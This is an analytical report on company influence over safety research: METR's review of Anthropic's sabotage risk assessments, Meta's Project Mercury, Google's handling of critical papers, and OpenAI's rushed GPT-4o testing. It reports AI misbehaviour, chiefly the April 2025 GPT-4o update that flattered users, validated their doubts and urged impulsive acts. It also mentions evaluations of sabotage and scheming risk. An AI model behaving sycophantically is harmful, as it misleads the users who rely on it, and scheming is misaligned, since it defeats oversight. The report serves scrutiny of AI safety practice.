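|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relies on company documents | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Runs her own tests | 90% | 30% | 3 |

Someone who starts with even odds that the assessment is sound should move to only 1.2 to 1 if the first evaluator agrees, but to 3 to 1 if the second does. Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. The first evaluator disagrees with 20% of biased assessments and 5% of sound ones, so her disagreement is four times as likely if the assessment is biased.

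METR's work falls between these two cases. For the 2025 sabotage report, it tried to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one before publishing, though it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which mattered for judging the model's capabilities. METR's agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 and automated research is stronger evidence because it depended much less on Anthropic's survey.

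The companies also influence evaluators in less direct ways. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Before approving the use of its private information, a company that disliked what METR was finding could also have withdrawn without the public knowing.

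More independent evidence often arrives only after a model's release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A company deciding whether to launch a model doesn't have that evidence. Public use also won't provide it for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release.

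## Meta's halted study of leaving Facebook

In 2020 Meta tested what happens to people who stop using Facebook, and it ended the project after participants reported feeling better. Lawyers suing the company say it buried evidence of harm, while Meta says the study didn't work. The research was about social media, but Meta also builds AI models, and outsiders know more from court filings about how it handled this result than they know about most safety research at AI companies.

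### Project Mercury

Most of the public evidence comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for several American school districts filed in November 2025. The districts were suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over harm to students' mental health. Their lawyers had obtained internal Meta documents through the lawsuit and quoted from them at length.

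Meta's researchers designed the experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in late 2019. They planned to ask a random group of people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. They would work with the survey firm Nielsen to measure well-being, political polarisation, news reading and daily social contact, using questionnaires and data from the two apps and participants' phones. They thought earlier studies by outsiders had shortcomings and described their own design as "of much higher quality".

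In a pilot study, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring themselves against others), according to slides from September 2020. The brief doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the changes. Meta then halted the project on the grounds that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers.

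Some staff weren't convinced. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if Meta didn't publish bad results and they leaked, it would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

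The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these messages to make Meta look bad. When Insurance Journal reported on the filing, the underlying documents weren't public and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how broadly the plaintiffs wanted to unseal them. The full conversations might show that most of the team agreed with the decision to stop, or that most opposed it.

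The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and then asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions. Project Mercury alone doesn't prove either answer false, since the brief doesn't show that the pilot included teenage girls. The plaintiffs cite a 2019 document in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. That is closer to what the senators asked about, although people's own explanations aren't a measured correlation.

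### Meta's defence

Stone replied in a series of posts, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better regardless of its actual effect on them. The researchers planned to work in stages, starting with a pilot to test whether their methods solved this problem. Stone said the study didn't continue because the methods failed. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who "believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better when they stopped, as public studies had already found. Fast Company reported that he suggested the company was disappointed by the failure of the methods, not by the result.

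This is a serious defence. A pilot tests whether a method works, and if it doesn't, a month-long version would cost more and still produce results nobody could interpret. Stopping then is ordinary scientific practice. Meta also gave much the same reason internally at the time, so it didn't invent the explanation for the court five years later.

### Experiments outside Meta

Other researchers have run similar experiments. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a paper on tools for limiting Facebook use, describes the largest one published by then. In that experiment, reported in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues randomly assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who left reported higher well-being, spent more time with family and friends, and kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

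*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited adults who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a random 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. After the election, they asked all participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

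| Platform | Participants | Improvement in emotional state | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 standard deviations | Below 0.01 |
| Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 standard deviations | 0.016 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A review cited by Allcott and colleagues found that psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the effect of six weeks without Facebook. The Instagram result was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the study's many other outcomes. The American magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the study had found little evidence of harm.

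Some people may be affected more than a small average suggests. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to be mainly among people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram mainly among women under 25. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, and patterns found this way often turn out to be due to chance.

This study wasn't fully independent of Meta, as eight of its 27 authors worked there, but Meta didn't pay the academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta began deactivating participants' accounts on 23 September 2020, the same month as the slides about the Mercury pilot. So around the time Meta gave up on one study of people leaving Facebook, it was helping to run a much larger one whose results it had no power to block. This counts against the idea that Meta was determined to hide any such effect. It also makes it harder for Meta to dismiss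 the method as worthless, although the election study's main purpose was to measure political attitudes.

Like the pilot, the outside experiments found that people report feeling better after leaving Facebook, but they don't show whether the pilot measured the size of the improvement correctly. In the election study, both groups left for the first week, so it measured the effect of five more weeks away, whereas Mercury's participants left for only one week. A simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.060. If the pilot had only a few hundred participants, it could have reliably detected only a much larger effect, and a clear result might have come from luck or the expectation problem that Stone described.

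### What participants expect

Researchers cannot use a placebo to blind a study of leaving Facebook, as they can in a drug trial, because participants know whether they have stopped using it. Participants who have read that Facebook causes depression may feel better because they expect to, or may only say they do because they think the researchers want that answer.

Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem by having the comparison group leave for a week. Everyone then knew the study was about leaving social media, and neither group had an obvious reason to be more eager to please. The three mood questions were also part of a long survey on politics, which may have made it harder to guess that mood was being studied. But participants still knew whether they had been away for six weeks or had returned after one. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that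 knowing they were in an experiment affected participants' answers.

Researchers could ask people beforehand whether they expected to feel better. In this invented example, two very different explanations produce the same average:

| Participants | Share | Improvement if expectations explain everything | Improvement if expectations don't matter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected to feel better | 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
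| Expected no change | 40% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If both groups improved equally, Meta's explanation would be wrong. But a difference between them wouldn't prove it right, because people whom Facebook makes unhappy may expect to feel better without it. Someone who sleeps badly after scrolling until 2 a.m. has good reason to expect an improvement. Stone's description of the pilot is therefore consistent with real harm as well as imagined harm. If expectations did spoil the pilot, it couldn't show whether Facebook was harmful.

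*Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, a newsletter that argues social media harms teenagers, overstates the case in the other direction by calling Mercury an experiment in which Meta's own researchers concluded that social media damages mental health. At least one employee saw a causal effect, but the quoted messages don't show that the team concluded this.

### Suppression or a failed pilot?

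Findings capture doesn't explain the pilot well. Researchers whose methods or judgement favoured Meta would probably not have reported that people felt better without its main product. The participants did report feeling better, and Meta doesn't dispute that.

Whether this was decision capture depends partly on who ended the study. If the research team decided that its method had failed, nobody overruled it, but if an executive ended the study because of the result when the team wanted to continue, that was suppression. The brief attributes the decision to Meta as a whole. Clegg's question shows that the finding reached a senior executive, but he doubted the reason for dismissing it.

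It would also help to know how Meta treats studies with the same weakness but more flattering results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues pointed out that Meta's researchers had been willing to use a looser threshold for statistical significance when studying the platform's benefits. If Meta drops self-reported findings only when they are unfavourable, it isn't really objecting to self-reports. A plan written before the pilot would be even better evidence. Stone's account would be much more convincing if that plan set out how the researchers would measure expectation effects and when they would stop.

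Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about expectations. But companies and universities leave many pilots unpublished, so not publishing this one is only weak evidence of suppression. Decision capture is far more likely than findings capture, but Meta may have honestly decided to abandon a flawed method.

### Other research in the filings

Some of Meta's other research is stronger evidence of decision capture because it can be compared with a public statement. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", such as losing control over the time they spent on it. In the internal results, which went to Mark Zuckerberg, 3.1% of users had severe problematic use and 55% had mild problematic use. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta then published an estimate that at most 3.1% of users had the problem. "Mild" may cover habits that few people would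 worry about, but if the brief describes both documents correctly, this is reframing, because calling 3.1% an upper bound hid the larger category from readers.

At a trial in August 2026, lawyers confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public promotion of a feature called "Take a Break". National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reported that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document admitted as evidence.

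Researchers also objected to how Meta presented their work. After a whistleblower leaked several internal studies of teenagers in 2021, Meta released the slides with notes that played down the conclusions. One of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus".

Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said in written answers to the US Senate that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. They often told him that he couldn't carry out a study or use a method because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Studies blocked before they began would leave no findings for a court to uncover. This is only one witness's account, but if it is accurate, Mercury may be unusual mainly because it got far enough to produce a result.

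### The lawsuits

In March 2026 a California jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million for harm to a 20-year-old's mental health (Yuan, 2026, *Zuckerberg testimony not convincing, juror says in Calif. social media trial*). A separate case in New Mexico ended with a $942 million fine for Meta (MLex, 2026). In May Meta settled with Breathitt County in Kentucky, one of the school districts behind the Mercury brief, before its case came to trial. About 1,200 districts had similar claims (Geo News, 2026, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*).

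A group of states then went to trial in Oakland, California, accusing Meta of designing its apps to addict children and of hiding the risks. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, argued in his opening statement that the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and hadn't deceived the public, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

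Meta and the states settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and may communicate directly with the states' attorneys general. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) also reported an injunction against misleading statements about safety features. The judge still had to approve the settlement, and it doesn't end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

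Meta denied the states' allegations, and *Meta To Mute Notifications During School Hours* (Leong, 2026) reports that it admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement is poor evidence about Mercury, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger penalty whether or not it hid anything. The trial also ended before the judge could rule on whether Meta had deceived its users.

### The same experiment with chatbots

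Researchers have since used this kind of experiment to study AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

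Participants again knew which group they were in, so an AI company could raise the same objection as Meta. But researchers from three universities were able to run the study by paying users and blocking websites. If a company stopped its own study of how chatbots affect people, outsiders could run another.

They can't do the same for a dangerous ability in a model the company hasn't released. But a company that halted a test of that ability would find it harder to blame the result on people's expectations, because whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't depend on what anyone has read about the company.

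## Control over publication at Google and OpenAI

Meta ended Project Mercury after a pilot, so there was never a full study to publish. Google intervened at a much later stage in 2020, after some of its researchers had finished a paper on the risks of large language models and submitted it to a conference. Reporters obtained drafts of that paper and of another that Google had asked its researchers to soften, so there is evidence of what the researchers wrote before Google intervened. No such draft has become public from OpenAI, where economists reportedly clashed with management over publication in 2025.

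### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. In September 2020 Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics, began writing a paper on the dangers of these models. Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had five other authors, four of them at Google.

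MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft. Its authors warned that training large language models uses a great deal of energy, that the training text is too large to check for racism and sexism, and that fluent machine writing can easily mislead people. They also thought the effort might be better spent on AI that understands language. They reported no new experiments and cited earlier research for most of their warnings. But the warnings applied to BERT, a model Google was using in its search engine.

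Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once. Google says Gebru resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her.

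Kacholia also objected to an email in which Gebru told women colleagues that writing documents about diversity at Google made no difference. Gebru had clashed with managers before over how the company treated women and Black employees. Her departure could have had several causes, so it is weaker evidence of suppression than the order to withdraw the paper.

### Google's objections

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks' notice but received the paper one day before the conference deadline, and that the paper ignored recent research on making language models more efficient and less biased.

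The first objection is that Google seems to have held this paper to an unusual standard in its review, although the authors may have broken the two-week rule. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Dean had known about it since October. He also acknowledged in his email that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

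The second objection is about accuracy. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink language models and measure their biases, though its authors thought these had not gone far enough. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that Dean later told staff the paper used environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He presumably meant a 2019 estimate that one method of developing a model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. If that estimate was a hundred times too high, the true figure was a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions. Gebru defended the citation by saying that many of Google's peers had cited the same research, but that doesn't show the estimate was accurate.

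A reviewer who found such an error would have been right to ask for a correction. But energy use was only one of the dangers the paper discussed, and Gebru and her coauthors could have revised that section in a few days. Gebru sent Kacholia six pages of replies and asked how to revise the paper. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she would either withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

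Removing the names would not have corrected any errors or omissions in the paper, but readers would no longer have known that Google employees wrote it. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name on weak research, so this isn't proof of a cover-up. But it suggests that Google cared at least as much about its association with the paper as about the paper's accuracy.

According to Gebru, Google's internal critique also described the paper as too bleak. Her manager, Samy Bengio, read the critique to her because Kacholia had told him not to send it. According to her memory and the notes she took at the time, it stated that all of Google's uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems she described. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

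The paper was probably a fair reading of the evidence overall, although it may have contained one badly wrong number. The conference's reviewers accepted it, and an academic who read it after it was submitted called it "middle of the road". Managers knew about these warnings before they tried to stop publication, so this looks like attempted suppression. Capture of research findings is a poor explanation, because five Google employees wrote a paper criticizing one of the company's most important technologies.

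Google failed to suppress the paper. A version without any Google affiliation appeared online in January 2021, listing "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author because, Mitchell said, the company had ordered her to remove her name. The dispute drew far more attention to the paper than a survey of known problems would normally get. Google fired Mitchell that February, saying she had taken confidential documents. According to Simonite's sources, she had been using a script to collect her notes about alleged discrimination from her work email.

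### Reviews of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics", including the oil industry, China and bias in Google's services. The report, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), quotes internal webpages that asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting some of this work. Three employees said the policy had begun in June. Reuters couldn't determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review, but found at least three other papers that Google had asked researchers to soften.

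| Subject of the paper | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation, and mentioned YouTube | Said these systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and mentioned no Google products |
| Understanding foreign languages | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Said the authors had used Google Translate, and separately that they had fixed inaccurate translations |
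| Private data that language models reveal | Said such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Omitted the legal risks |

The first case has the best evidence, because Reuters saw a draft and heard the internal correspondence. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide the real challenges. The change went well beyond tone and reframed the issue, replacing a warning about disinformation in the draft with a reference to accurate information in the published paper. The account of the translation paper comes from a single unnamed source.

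In February 2021, Reuters obtained an email in which Nicholas Carlini, an author of the third paper, told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits, such as replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". Google answered that it had no problem with the paper's subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms the authors had used inaccurately. "Concerns" isn't a legal term, though lawyers may well know more about European privacy law than computer scientists do. Google let the authors publish their main finding, that language models can reveal personal data from their training, so the reframing was milder than in the recommendation paper.

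Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three papers Reuters found would be at most 1.5% of that total, but Reuters presumably missed some cases, and the count leaves out any research that Google's staff decided not to propose.

Google kept the extra review and promised to make it clearer. At a staff meeting in February, Dean admitted that the process "is and was confusing". Another executive said a questionnaire would help researchers assess the risks of their projects, and that most papers would not need extra vetting. But a Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would require more input from lawyers and product teams.

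In 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it harder to publish research. Three former researchers said it was especially reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use or papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the new rules delayed some papers by six months.

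Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* noted that Google DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published that research. Keeping an invention from competitors is different from hiding a danger, although a single rule requiring several approvals can have both effects.

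### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects jobs and businesses. According to Fortune (2024), their team was part of Miles Brundage's group until he left in October 2024, when it moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, described highly capable AI as "a potential source of economic disruption". Another, OpenAI's *Senior Economist*, which was online in July 2025, said the team was helping to shape the global conversation about AI and economic growth. The difference in emphasis may only reflect a difference between the two jobs.

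In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, at least two members of the research team had left, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he reportedly described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as name problems. OpenAI denied that it was suppressing unfavourable research.

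METR's page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. METR had hired him by November. But Wired's account of the dispute relies on unnamed sources, and in his message, as reported, Cunningham complains about the team's role without identifying a blocked paper.

It is therefore impossible to tell whether an accurate finding existed before OpenAI intervened. If managers refused to release the economists' finished analysis of job losses, that would be suppression, whereas turning down the project at the start would be topic selection. Managers and economists may also have honestly disagreed about quality, since forecasts of job losses are very uncertain and a company might reasonably hold back a weak one.

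Kwon's memo doesn't settle this either. A company that sells AI can reasonably look for ways to help people who lose work because of it, but an estimate of how many jobs are at risk is equally accurate with or without a proposed remedy. If OpenAI required a remedy before publication, it would delay the findings for which nobody has a good remedy, and governments may most need to see those.

OpenAI has since published some unwelcome estimates. Its economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warned against overstating immediate disruption, but also against understating the long-term effects. These publications are good evidence against a blanket ban on bad news, but weaker evidence about what happened in 2025, because the company may have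 relaxed its rules after the criticism or published only the milder estimates.

OpenAI's undated blog post *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the subjects the economists study. It explains how they choose topics but not who decides whether to publish the results, which was the issue in the Wired report.

### From blocked papers to unwritten ones

Control over publication, like the legal advice at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, can turn decision capture into findings capture. When managers block or soften a paper, its authors and their colleagues learn what the company will refuse. A paper takes months to write, so researchers who want to publish have a reason to choose a safer subject next time. Those who object most strongly may leave.

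In this invented example, researchers would write 20 critical papers a year if they could publish freely, and the company blocks half of those they propose:

| Year | Proposed | Blocked | Published | Never proposed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The company blocks half the proposals every year. The number of blocked papers falls from 10 in the first year to 1 in the third, which makes the company seem more tolerant, but the number of missing papers rises from 10 to 19. An investigator could find all 10 missing papers in the company's files in the first year, but only one of the 19 in the third.

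The most direct evidence that this happens comes from before 2020. Simonite reports that when Mitchell joined Google in 2016, she learned the company had spent months debating whether to release its first paper on fairness in machine learning. For her own first publication there, she worked on software that detects smiles, partly because people see smiles as positive. She still had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender. She seems to have chosen her topic with the company's reaction in mind, but this is one researcher's account of one paper.

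The evidence from after Gebru's departure consists mostly of fears. Some Google researchers worried that the company would police their work more closely, and Bender predicted "a chilling effect" on research into AI ethics, but neither is evidence that anyone abandoned a project. Pressure from managers also wasn't the only possible reason for researchers to stay silent. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's manner could lead colleagues to avoid certain technical topics, for fear of being drawn into arguments about race and gender.

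Departures are better documented, but people leave for many reasons. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google, resigned over its treatment of Gebru. Bengio left for Apple, but his farewell email, quoted by Fortune (2021), didn't mention the dispute. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained, and that the others had been "individually giving up". He was describing the company's turn towards products, a broader complaint than interference with publication. A company can also replace the people it loses, and Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and planned to hire more.

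Critics outside the company can also decline its funding. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google in protest. If the academics most critical of Google refuse its money, the researchers it funds will be friendlier to it on average, even if Google never considers applicants' opinions when awarding grants.

Gebru had a different experience in Microsoft's research division, which was relatively isolated from the rest of the business. While she worked there, she and Joy Buolamwini published evidence that face-analysis software from Microsoft and IBM was highly inaccurate for Black women. A Microsoft product manager questioned her about the study, but the research division promoted a newspaper article about it on its homepage. If Google's review discouraged critical research, the number of critical papers by its staff should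 have fallen after June 2020 relative to the number from Microsoft. Records of research proposals at each company would be a better test, because they would distinguish papers that managers refused from papers that nobody proposed.

There is good evidence that some researchers leave after disputes over publication, but only thin evidence that those who stay drop critical topics. Researchers who leave may continue their work elsewhere. Gebru began raising money for an independent research institute, and Cunningham now studies at METR how AI might speed up its own development. They no longer need a company's approval to publish, but they have lost access to its internal data. OpenAI's economists say this data shows them how people are using AI in real time, and Cunningham presumably can't use it at METR.

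## Testing and warnings before two releases of GPT-4o

A company can miss a danger without blocking any research if it launches a product before its staff have had time to look for problems. This may have happened in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days to test it. In April 2025, some staff noticed a problem with an update to the same model, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

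### Nine days in May 2024

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, describe the first launch using interviews with unnamed current and former employees. OpenAI chose 13 May because Google was due to present new AI features the next day. Safety staff worked days of 20 hours or more and pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date couldn't change. The staff hadn't entirely finished or verified their tests by the launch, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe.

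Three people gave The Washington Post a similar account, in an article printed by the Sun Journal. Testers squeezed the testing into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it began. Many employees were dismayed, although they expected the model to pass.

In these accounts, leaders refused a request for more time, and the only test result they had was favourable. Nobody says that they overrode a finding about the model. But a favourable result means little if the tests were too short to be likely to find a flaw. Suppose each day of testing has a 3% chance of exposing a model's hidden flaw. The flawed model would pass a one-day test 97% of the time, and a sound model would always pass.

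| Days of testing | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of missing it | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 24% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 60 | 84% | 16% | 6.2 |
| 180 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 240 |

After nine days of testing, a sound model is only 1.3 times as likely as a flawed one to produce a clean result. Even completely honest testers could have almost nothing to report. The last row corresponds roughly to the six months of testing that GPT-4 got, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

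Working longer hours can speed up some tests, but not those that require a waiting period. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a study of whether the model's voice could change people's political opinions. Researchers surveyed the more than 3,800 participants again a week later to see if the effect had lasted. The study would have taken up most of the nine days, but it didn't have to fit into them because OpenAI had launched the model without voice output.

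### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, which contradicts Fortune's sources. But he agreed that the schedule was too tight and said the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again."

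He also said that he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This counts in the company's favour, since leaders who plan to ignore bad news don't usually prepare an alternative. But the plan could only work if the team had enough time to find anything alarming.

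The model also had more than nine days of testing in total. According to the system card, OpenAI evaluated it throughout development, and outside testers began working with early versions in March. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested it after the launch. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which means deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals with disastrous results.

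Neither of them assessed persuasion, and the hurried verdict may have been wrong about that risk. One of Fortune's sources said a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views or actions. OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model with that rating. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the correct rating was "medium".

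OpenAI may be right that the test was flawed. The system card, published three months after the launch, puts the model only just inside the medium range. The model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, and no more persuasive overall. A jump from the bottom of "medium" to "high" would be large, and a faulty test could explain it. But OpenAI didn't tell Fortune what the flaw was, so outsiders can't check. The company also said that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is decent evidence against obvious dangers, but slow changes in users' opinions caused by a chatbot would be hard to notice.

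If the researcher was right, the launch-day assessment was wrong and nobody at OpenAI yet had an accurate one. That would be findings capture, caused by a deadline set for commercial reasons. If the researcher was wrong, the model was as safe as the testers thought, although their evidence was weak.

OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. But in April 2025, eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One tester, quoted by City AM, called this "reckless".

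### What OpenAI measured in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a bad launch. Sycophancy here means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

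OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and some of the results below come from their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
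| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to go on to the user trial |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, how much people used ChatGPT | Users preferred the update and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Their own impression after long conversations | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
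| Sycophancy test | Not part of the launch process | None |

The user trial could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether it had improved. Both flattery and better answers would raise the count.

OpenAI also had a reason to be wary of judging the update by how often people came back. In late 2024 its researchers and a team at MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. More use therefore wasn't clearly a sign of a better product, though the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed people, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

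OpenAI had to choose between good test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Five days in public

The update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. Users complained straight away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, much shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

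By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

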